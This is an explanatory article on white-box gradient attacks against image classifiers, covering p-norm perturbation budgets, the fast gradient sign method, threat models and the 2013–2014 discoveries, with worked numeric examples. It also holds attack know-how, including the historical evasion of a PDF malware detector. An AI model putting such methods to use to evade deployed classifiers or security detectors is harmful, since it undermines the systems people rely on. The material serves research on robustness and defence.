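# White-box gradient attacks with p-norm-bounded perturbations

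## Adversarial examples and what a white-box attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, within stated limits, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The usual example is a photograph that anyone can still recognise but that an image classifier now puts in the wrong class. White-box gradient attacks are the standard way to make such inputs. The attacker reads the model's weights (the numbers set by training), computes how the model's error varies with each pixel, and changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error. The attacker also limits the p-norm of the change, a measure of its overall size, to keep the new image close to the original, in the hope that people will not notice the difference.

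### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier is a function that takes a list x of pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). For example, a 28-by-28 greyscale image from MNIST, a common dataset of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 values. The function outputs a list of k scores, z₁ to zₖ, one for each class. These scores are called logits, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest one.

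A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people then read as probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes the predicted class. It is used to define a loss, a single number that measures how badly the output fits the true class y. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, which is zero when the model gives the true class a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0.

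The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. The loss indicates this less reliably. If it is below log 2, about 0.69, the true class has more than half the probability, so the answer must be right. If it is above log k, where k is the number of classes, the true class has a probability below 1/k, so some other class must be ahead. With ten classes, log k is about 2.30, and a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can go with either a right or a wrong answer. Raising the loss is therefore close to, but not the same as, seeking a wrong answer.

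### The input gradient

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower its loss. In the lecture slides *Adversarial Examples*, Pardo (2020) writes the training step as θ ← θ − η∇L, where θ is the weights, η is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Backpropagation computes that gradient by applying the chain rule backwards through the network, layer by layer.

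An attacker runs the same backpropagation used in training, but continues it to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the image so that the loss increases, rather than decreases as in training.

A classifier small enough to work through by hand takes a four-pixel image as input and has two classes (A and B) and no hidden layers. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. The image's true class is A.

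| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for A | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights for B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Original image | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Input gradient | −1.13 | 0.76 | −0.38 | 0.76 |
| Changed image | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For the original image, the logits are 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B. The margin is 0.5, the softmax gives A a probability of 0.62, and the loss is 0.47. The input gradient is the difference between the two rows of weights, (3, −2, 1, −2), multiplied by −0.38, the negative of B's probability. To increase the loss, the attacker follows the gradient's signs, darkening pixels 1 and 3 and brightening pixels 2 and 4.

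Suppose no pixel may change by more than 0.1. Moving every pixel by the full 0.1 in the direction of the sign of its loss gradient lowers the margin by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 2) = 0.8, from 0.5 to −0.3. The loss rises to 0.85 and the model answers B. Brightening all four pixels by 0.1 is a change of the same size in a different direction, and it leaves the margin at 0.5 because the four effects cancel.

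In this example, the gradient of the same loss with respect to A's weights is −0.38 times the image, so a training step would add a multiple of the image to those weights. The attack instead adds a multiple of the weights to the image.

In a network with hidden layers the input gradient is no longer the same combination of weights everywhere, but computing it takes nothing beyond the chain rule. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 paper whose online copy dates from 2017), wrote it out for a network with one hidden layer and a single output g between 0 and 1. With hᵤ for the output of hidden unit u, aᵤ for the weight from that unit to the output and vᵤᵢ for the weight from pixel i to the unit, the derivative for pixel i is

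∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) × Σᵤ aᵤ hᵤ(1 − hᵤ) vᵤᵢ

The sum runs over every path from the pixel to the output. The factor g(1 − g) in front can make the whole gradient too small to be useful to the attacker, even when the path from pixel to output is intact. At g = 0.999, the factor is about 0.001. Lecturers at the University of Oslo (2021) therefore advise attackers to differentiate the logits and leave out the softmax. In the four-pixel example, the gradient of the margin is (3, −2, 1, −2) for every image, while the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of A approaches 1.

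### Threat models

Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) calls these error-generic and error-specific attacks. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so targeted attacks are never easier, and with only two classes the distinction disappears. Biggio and colleagues pointed out that if an attack barely crosses the decision boundary, a defender can undo it by shifting the threshold slightly. They therefore had their attacker push the score as far into the wrong class as the limits allowed.

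The current reference for levels of attacker knowledge is the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute. It describes a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. The definition also includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows what defence the system uses. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues acknowledge that these are very strong assumptions, and justify them by the need to test systems against the worst case.

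A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside, but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient from many queries. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the decision boundary. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model and use its gradients to create an adversarial example that may also fool the real system.

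Everything between these extremes is gray-box. The attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or may know the weights but not the training data. This difference matters greatly for gradient attacks, because computing an input gradient requires the architecture and the weights but not the training data. Someone who has downloaded a model with published weights can therefore mount the full attack, even though that person would be a gray-box attacker under the strict NIST wording. In their chapter on white-box evasion, Vassilev and colleagues themselves require only knowledge of the architecture and parameters, which is the sense that matters for gradients.

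The changes an attacker may make depend on the type of input. In an image, each pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and the p-norm of the whole perturbation must not exceed a bound ε, called the budget. Deleting an object from a PDF file tends to corrupt it, whereas adding one is easy, so Biggio and colleagues allowed their attacker only to add objects.

### Two forms of the attacker's problem

Write δ for the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds to the image x. A fixed-budget attack looks for the highest loss that the budget allows:

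maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, with every pixel of x + δ in [0, 1]

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the inner half of a larger problem, in which the trainer picks the weights that keep the attacker's best result low. A minimum-norm attack turns the question round and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer:

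minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to the answer at x + δ being wrong, with every pixel of x + δ in [0, 1]

In a targeted attack, the model must output the class the attacker chose. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that finding the closest input that meets this condition can be very hard to do directly. The first people to try it on deep networks instead minimised a weighted sum of the squared distance and the loss, and searched for the weighting that gave the closest adversarial example.

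Both problems can be solved exactly for the four-pixel classifier. With a budget of 0.1 per pixel, the highest loss is 0.85. The smallest equal change that reaches the boundary is 0.5 / 8 = 0.0625 per pixel, and a larger change in the same direction flips the predicted class. A minimum-norm result covers all budgets, since every ε above that smallest size admits an adversarial example. A fixed-budget result applies to only one ε, but it also shows how high the loss can get within that budget.

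Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attack and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They reported a robust accuracy of 46% against the strongest white-box attacks they tried. The same network reached 64% against weaker attacks made without access to it, so its robust accuracy depended on what the attacker knew.

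Even the lower of two such figures is only an upper limit on robust accuracy for the same images and budget, because an attack that fails on an image may have missed an adversarial example that a better search would find. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, Croce and Hein ran a stronger set of attacks on more than 50 defended models in 2020 and obtained lower figures in all cases but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

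### The discoveries of 2013

Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of deliberately fooling classifiers to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently began using gradients to attack neural networks.

Biggio and colleagues came from computer security, and their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting about a hundred keywords. They attacked neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier, by adding keywords to malicious files. Five to ten additions were enough to get nearly any file past a linear support vector machine. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the attacker kept adding the keyword with the most useful weight until its count reached the maximum allowed, then moved on to the next. An attacker who had only 100 sample files and a copy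 of the detector they had built themselves did nearly as well as one who knew everything. The neural networks seemed much harder to evade, but Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions of the output, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls. When they added a term that drew the search towards legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name. They attacked several image classifiers trained on MNIST, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and QuocNet, a larger network built at Google. On MNIST, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left it at 51%. The 0% was expected because the search ran until the network failed, but readers were surprised by how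 small the perturbations were. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the eye could not tell the altered photographs from the originals.

Surprisingly, the same altered image also often fooled a second network with a different design, or one that Szegedy and colleagues had trained on different data. This made it hard to dismiss the failures as accidents of one training run. The same experiments showed that a shallow softmax classifier, only slightly more complex than the four-pixel one above, fails too, but many readers thought only deep networks had this flaw.

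The two groups also meant different things by a small change. Biggio and colleagues used distance as a proxy for the attacker's effort, so a limit of 50 added keywords restricted how much work the attacker could do, regardless of how the file looked to a person. Szegedy and colleagues used distance as a proxy for visual similarity. Later work on images mostly kept that second meaning, and Mądry and colleagues said they chose the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity.

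## Measuring a perturbation with a p-norm

To keep a perturbation within a budget, an attacker needs a rule for adding up the changes to individual pixels. For a perturbation δ with n values, the p-norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

for any p of 1 or more. Some papers write it as Lₚ or ℓₚ. As p grows, the largest entry makes up more and more of the sum, and in the limit the formula gives the ∞-norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single value. Most work on adversarial examples uses p = ∞ or p = 2. Some uses p = 1, or a count of changed values that goes by the name of p = 0.

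The attacker's best perturbation depends on p. The four-pixel classifier had a margin of 0.5 on the original image. Each row of the table gives the perturbation that lowers this margin most under one p-norm limit.

| Limit | Best perturbation | ∞-norm | 2-norm | 1-norm | Values changed | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞-norm of 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.30 |
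| 2-norm of 0.2 | (−0.14, 0.09, −0.05, 0.09) | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 4 | −0.35 |
| 1-norm of 0.4 | (−0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | −0.70 |
| One changed value | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1.00 |

### What each norm permits

Under the ∞-norm, changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker moves every pixel by the full 0.1. Mathematicians call the set of all perturbations within a budget a ball, whatever its shape. The ∞-norm ball is a square for two values, a cube for three and a hypercube for more. At its corners every value has changed by exactly ε, and attacks tend to end at or near a corner. In *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) moved the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by the sign of the gradient, as in the first row of the table. This changed an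 average of 3,071.9 of the 3,072 values in an image. The result looks like faint noise over the whole picture.

The 2-norm is straight-line distance, and its ball is a circle, a sphere or the equivalent in more dimensions. Because the formula squares each change, doubling the change to one pixel uses four times as much of the squared budget. The attacker does best by changing each pixel in proportion to its gradient, so a few pixels that matter a lot change much more than the rest. Dividing the 2-norm by √n gives the root-mean-square change per value, which is a measure of the typical change.

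The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes. A change of 0.1 adds the same amount to the norm on any pixel, so the attacker puts the whole change into the pixel with the steepest gradient. The 1-norm ball is a diamond for two values and an octahedron for three, and at each corner only one value has changed. Korotkova and Katrutsa built attacks that move toward these corners. With a 1-norm limit of 64/255, about 0.25, the attacks changed between one and three values per image on average.

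For p = 0, people count how many values have changed and ignore by how much. This count is not a norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm, but doubling a perturbation leaves the number of changed values the same. The p-norm formula also fails at p = 0, where its exponent 1/p is undefined. If only one of two values may change, the permitted perturbations form a cross along the two axes, and only the range of valid pixel values limits the length of its arms. The attacker can therefore change a few pixels as strongly as the image format permits. In colour images, the count also depends on whether each pixel or each colour value is counted. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, counted a pixel once if any of its red, green and blue values had changed. An earlier attack counted each colour separately, so the same edited pixel could count as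 three changes.

Other values of p are also possible. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓₚ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) attacked nine types of image classifier with p between 1 and 2. They looked for perturbations both sparse (a few values carry most of the change) and smooth (neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts). Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise, although the best value varied with the model and the dataset. They measured sparsity and smoothness by formula, so the result describes the perturbations' structure, not their visibility.

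### How one norm bounds another

Two chains of inequalities link the norms of any perturbation with n values:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁

‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n ‖δ‖∞

The first chain follows from squaring. The squared 2-norm is the square of the largest entry plus other nonnegative terms. The squared 1-norm contains all the squares plus nonnegative products of different entries. All three norms are equal when only one value has changed, as in the last two rows of the table. The second chain holds because the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares, which is never more than the largest square. Equality holds in this chain when every value has changed by the same amount.

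The gap between the norms can grow with n, so it can be very large for real images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colours each, or 3,072 values. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a change of 1/255 is one level. If every value moves by 8 levels, the ∞-norm is 8/255, or about 0.031. The 2-norm is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, and the 1-norm is 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. Classifiers often take in ImageNet photographs at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Moving all of them by only 4 levels gives a 2-norm of about 6.1 and a 1-norm of about 2,361. Each value changes half as much as in the CIFAR-10 example, but the 2-norm is three and a half times as large.

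ε therefore has no meaning without the norm and the number of values in the image. Korotkova and Katrutsa attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.37% normal accuracy, using an ε of 64/255 under two norms. The sign attack under the ∞-norm cut accuracy to 20.90%, while the strongest 1-norm attack left it at 92.08%. These figures mostly reflect the sizes of the two balls, though Korotkova and Katrutsa write that other norms generally give more effective attacks than the 1-norm. The ∞-norm attacker could change the image by a total of 771, and the 1-norm attacker by 0.25. A common 1-norm budget for CIFAR-10, used by Croce and Hein (2021) in *Mind the Box*, is 12, which is 48 times as large as the one in this comparison.

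The effect of a 2-norm budget also depends on image resolution. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.5 can change every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 levels, but every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by only a third of a level. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, used a 2-norm budget of 5, which was below the point where people notice the noise, according to their pilot data. Spread evenly, that budget would change each value by 3.3 levels at 224 × 224, but by 23 levels on a CIFAR-10 image.

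To keep the change per value constant, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proposed scaling the budget with the number of values:

εₚ = ε∞ × n^(1/p)

The budgets in the first three rows of the four-pixel table follow this rule, with n = 4 and ε∞ = 0.1. The attacks still differ in strength, because the attacker has more perturbations to choose from as p falls. By the second chain of inequalities, the scaled 2-norm ball contains the ∞-norm ball, and the scaled 1-norm ball contains both. The new margin therefore drops from −0.30 for p = ∞ to −0.35 for p = 2 and −0.70 for p = 1.

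The rule does not make resolutions equivalent either. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to several sizes and attacked classifiers at each size under the 2-norm. They divided ε² by n to get the mean squared change per value, which puts all sizes on one scale. The change needed for a given success rate still fell as resolution rose. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the design of the networks.

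### The customary budgets

Researchers have settled on a few budgets for each dataset. The table gives them on the scale from 0 to 1, along with the largest 2-norm a perturbation can have within the ∞-norm budget.

| Dataset | Values per image | ∞-norm budget | Largest 2-norm within it | 2-norm budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
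| ImageNet (224 × 224) | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 | – |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet figures come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust accuracy. *RobustBench* has no 2-norm budget for ImageNet and does not cover MNIST. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with 2-norm budgets up to 4.5 and noted that changes of that size could also confuse people.

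On CIFAR-10, with values scaled from 0 to 1, neither the 2-norm ball of radius 0.5 nor the ∞-norm ball of radius 8/255 contains the other. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a 2-norm more than three times the limit. A change of 0.5 to a single value stays within the 2-norm limit but is about 16 times the ∞-norm limit. Robust accuracy under one limit therefore does not determine robust accuracy under the other.

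The argument for an ∞-norm limit goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow and colleagues, and rests on the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image cannot record differences smaller than one level, which is 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to them. This argument supports a budget below one level, but the customary budgets are 4 levels for ImageNet, 8 for CIFAR-10 and about 77 for MNIST, so they need a different justification.

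Goodfellow and colleagues justified their choice of ε for MNIST by noting that the digits are almost purely black and white. Each pixel records little more than "ink" or "no ink", and a classifier should cope with values that vary within a range 0.5 wide, so they set ε to 0.25. They reported that people could still read the digits without difficulty. Mądry and colleagues later used 0.3 for MNIST and 8 levels for CIFAR-10, without giving a reason for either figure in the main text. They did point out that ε has an upper limit, because with more than 0.5 per pixel an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then recover the correct label.

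Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier work, reasoning that the true class of an image should stay the same anywhere within them. That is a weaker requirement than invisibility, since a person can notice a change and still name the object. Duhme and colleagues say that researchers often choose ε arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few examples. In their own comparison, they set a separate ε for each model, dataset and norm, aiming to reduce accuracy under attack to one third of normal. This makes perturbations comparable across norms, but the models' robustness can then be compared only by the ε each one needed, not by accuracy.

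Comparisons can also be mistaken when papers use different pixel scales. Mądry and colleagues write the CIFAR-10 budget as 8, while others write the same budget as 8/255 or 0.031. Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known ImageNet example has an ε of 0.007, which is one 8-bit pixel level on the input scale of the network they attacked but would be nearly two levels on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Pixel range and rounding

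The attacker must keep every pixel value between 0 and 1 as well as staying within the budget. Under the ∞-norm, the attacker can apply both limits to each pixel separately. A pixel with value x can take any value between x − ε and x + ε that is also between 0 and 1. Most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to 0 or 1, so they can move far in only one direction.

The range has a much greater effect under the 1-norm. With a budget of 12, reaching a corner of the ball would mean changing one value by 12, but no value can change by more than 1. Croce and Hein worked out the best step that respects both limits. The attacker moves the value with the steepest gradient to 0 or 1, then repeats this with the next steepest until the total change reaches 12. A random pixel value has on average 0.5 of room in either direction, so this takes roughly 24 values, under 1% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image.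 Earlier 1-norm attacks applied the two limits one after the other, which left part of the permitted set out of reach. Croce and Hein found that these attacks had made models look more robust than they were.

An attacker usually treats pixel values as continuous, but saving the image as an 8-bit file rounds each one to the nearest level. If the original image was already in 8 bits, any change of less than half a level disappears. A perturbation that moves every value by exactly 8 levels is preserved, unless it would push some values outside the pixel range. Rounding can make individual changes smaller or larger, so a 2-norm perturbation may lose part of its effect or slightly exceed its bound.

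One of the 1-norm attacks that Korotkova and Katrutsa tested spread its budget of 64/255 over almost 3,000 values, or about a fiftieth of a level each. Rounding would erase nearly all of that in an 8-bit file. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely matters for a sign attack with an ε of 0.1 but does matter for their own, much smaller perturbations. When rounding spoiled an attack, they adjusted pixels one level at a time until the model failed again, and this always worked. In one extreme case on ImageNet, they fooled a network by changing only the last bit of each stored value.

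### Why researchers use p-norms

Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance measure perfectly matches human judgements of similarity, and they took no position on which norm is best. They used p-norms because earlier attacks and defences had used them. Researchers dispute whether these norms set the right limit on an attacker, but the norms have clear practical advantages.

A p-norm lets anyone with the original and perturbed images check exactly whether an attack stayed within its limit ε, without asking human judges. A shared norm and limit also make results from different papers comparable. Croce and colleagues could rank more than 120 results because every attack on a given leaderboard had the same norm and the same ε. The comparison is less strict for ImageNet, where they apply an ε of 4/255 to models of any input resolution and treat resolution as a design choice.

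Norms also make the attacker's search easier. For p of 1 or more, the ball is convex, so a straight line between two permitted perturbations never leaves it. When a step of the search leaves the ball, the attacker can move back to the nearest permitted point with a simple formula for p = 2 and p = ∞. For p = 1, Croce and Hein gave a method that is nearly as fast and also keeps pixels within their valid range. A limit on the number of changed values doesn't give a convex set. If the limit is one, changing only pixel 1 and changing only pixel 2 are both permitted, but the perturbation halfway between them changes both pixels. The count also jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a pixel changes, so it has no useful gradient.

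## One step along the gradient

In a deep network, unlike in the four-pixel classifier, the gradient changes as the attacker moves away from the original image. The simplest attack computes the gradient only once, at the original image, then steps to the edge of the perturbation budget as though the loss were linear.

### The best step under each norm

Write g for the input gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation δ,

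L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

where g·δ is the dot product, g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ. The attacker cannot change L(x, y), so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible within the budget. Hölder's inequality sets the upper limit. For any two vectors,

g·δ ≤ ‖g‖_q × ‖δ‖ₚ, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm in this formula is the dual norm of the p-norm. Because ‖δ‖ₚ is at most ε, the gain is at most ε‖g‖_q. The attacker reaches that limit by choosing

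δᵢ = ε × sign(gᵢ) × (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1)

Multiplying each δᵢ by gᵢ and adding the products gives exactly ε‖g‖_q. When p is ∞, 2 or 1, q is 1, 2 or ∞, and the formula gives the same three kinds of step as for the four-pixel classifier. The table shows these steps for a three-value input with g = (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and ε = 0.1.

| Limit | Best step | Step in the example | Dual norm of g | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
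| p = ∞ | ε sign(g) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| p = 2 | ε g / ‖g‖₂ | (0.088, −0.044, 0.015) | 0.678 | 0.068 |
| p = 1 | ε on the steepest value only | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The ∞-norm attacker gains the most because all three budgets are 0.1, and the ∞-norm ball of that size contains the other two balls. With budgets scaled to the number of values, as in the four-pixel table, the gains are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.18.

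The step for p = ∞ is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

x′ = x + ε sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired class and subtracts the sign of its gradient rather than adding it. The sign discards the gradient's size, so the step is full-sized even when a confident model produces a tiny gradient, unless rounding has made the gradient exactly zero.

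In the lecture notes *IFT 6756*, Godbout, Mercier and Raparthy (2021) prove without using Hölder's inequality that this step is best. Each δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, so gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, with equality when δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ). Because the argument treats each value separately, the attacker can clip any pixel to [0, 1] and still have the best linear step. Under the 2-norm, clipping leaves part of the budget unused.

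For the four-pixel classifier, the dual norm of the loss gradient is 3.02, so the formula predicts an increase of 0.30 at ε = 0.1. The loss rose by 0.38, from 0.47 to 0.85, because cross-entropy gets steeper as the margin falls. The sign step is still the best one because the loss depends only on the margin, which is exactly linear in the input.

### Why many pixels help the attacker

If every pixel moves by ε up or down at random, the effects on the loss mostly cancel, and their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ε‖g‖₂. With the sign step, every effect has the same direction, so the sum is ε‖g‖₁.

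If the entries of g are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Then ‖g‖₁ is about nσ√(2/π) and ‖g‖₂ is about σ√n, so the gain from the sign step is about √(2n/π) times the standard deviation of the gain from a random step. This ratio is about 22 for an MNIST digit, 44 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, and 310 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. A random perturbation almost never does comparable damage, so a network can withstand heavy noise and still fail on a much smaller perturbation that follows the gradient.

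Real gradients are not exactly Gaussian. In general the ratio is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which lies between 1 and √n by the standard inequalities between norms. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured both norms on a range of trained CIFAR-10 networks and found them almost exactly proportional, as they would be if the entries behaved like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size.

It is harder to say whether a classifier becomes more vulnerable as its input grows. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it does. If a linear unit has n inputs and its weights have average size m, the sign step changes its output by εmn, which grows in proportion to n while ε stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this growth rate. Before training, engineers set a unit's weights at random with a typical size of 1/√n, so that its output does not grow with n. The change is then about ε√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues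 proved that this growth rate holds for most standard feedforward designs at the start of training, whichever p-norm the attacker uses, provided that the budget allows the same change per value.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, had objected that the unit's ordinary output also grows with n, so the perturbation's effect does not grow relative to it. They trained a linear support vector machine to tell 3s from 7s, first on 28 × 28 digits and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Fooling it on 99% of test digits took a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

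The two results differ because they assume different weights. Tanay and Griffin's classifier had smooth weights that followed the broad shapes of the digits, so the output for a normal digit grew as fast as the attacker's change. When the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the normal output grows only as √n and the attacker's change grows faster. Trained networks seem to keep some of this randomness. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, which adds no information. Accuracy on normal images stayed the same, but the 1-norm of the gradient grew with √n and the networks became easier to fool. Training on adversarial examples weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it. More pixels therefore give the attacker more inputs to change, but a classifier with suitable weights need not become more vulnerable.

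### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the sign step on several kinds of classifier. One was a maxout network, a deep network in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Another was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which classifies an input by how close it is to a learned centre. They also attacked a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them.

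| Model | Images | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Average of 12 maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Generative model | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
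| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

On unaltered images, the logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% and the generative model had one of 0.88%. The CIFAR-10 budget is not directly comparable with the usual 8/255 because Goodfellow and colleagues first rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

These models are now of historical interest, but undefended networks have not become more robust. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that was 94.1% accurate on CIFAR-10. Their attack took 100 small steps, limited the total perturbation to three 8-bit levels, and reduced the model's accuracy to 3.7%.

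### Does linearity cause the weakness?

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude attack as evidence that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. Deep networks behave this way, they argued, because designers choose nearly linear units, which are easy to train. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples sit in countless tiny pockets, like the rational numbers among the reals, and attributed this to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

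"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives three pieces of evidence that adversarial examples arise because models are too linear. First, as a digit moved steadily along the sign direction, the logits changed in nearly straight segments and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. This is strong evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Second, the strongly nonlinear RBF network still made many mistakes but assigned them very low confidence. Third, different models often made the same mistakes on examples built against a maxout network. When a shallow softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an example, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%.

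All this shows that the loss is close enough to linear for one step to work, at least on those networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found the same in a different way. Across CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of training, the average size of the loss gradient almost completely determined how often an attack succeeded. But they limited perturbations to only 0.5% of the pixel range, just over one 8-bit level.

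A large gradient only partly explains the vulnerability, because something must make the gradient large in directions that people ignore, and linearity alone does not. Tanay and Griffin showed this with a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples. In its 100 × 100 pixel images, the left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A support vector machine trained on these images gives no weight to the left half and weights the right half evenly. To change its classification of an image with a black half, an attacker must turn that half past mid-grey, and by then a person would change their answer too. The classifier meets both of Goodfellow and colleagues' conditions, since it is linear and has 10,000 inputs.

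Tanay and Griffin also doubted that linear models and deep networks fail in the same way. The perturbation that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is plainly visible and looks like an average 3 minus an average 7, while the one that fools a deep network on photographs is faint and looks like noise.

They proposed boundary tilting instead. Photographs and digits occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, and in some directions they hardly vary. A classifier can tilt its decision boundary along such a direction without changing its answers on real images. Suppose a classifier's score is pixel 1 − 0.5, it answers "light" when the score is positive, and pixel 2 is exactly 0.5 in every real image. Adding 10 × (pixel 2 − 0.5) to the score changes none of its answers on real images. But if pixel 1 is 0.8, flipping the answer used to take a change of 0.3 to that pixel, and now takes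 a change of only 0.3/11, or about 0.027, to each pixel.

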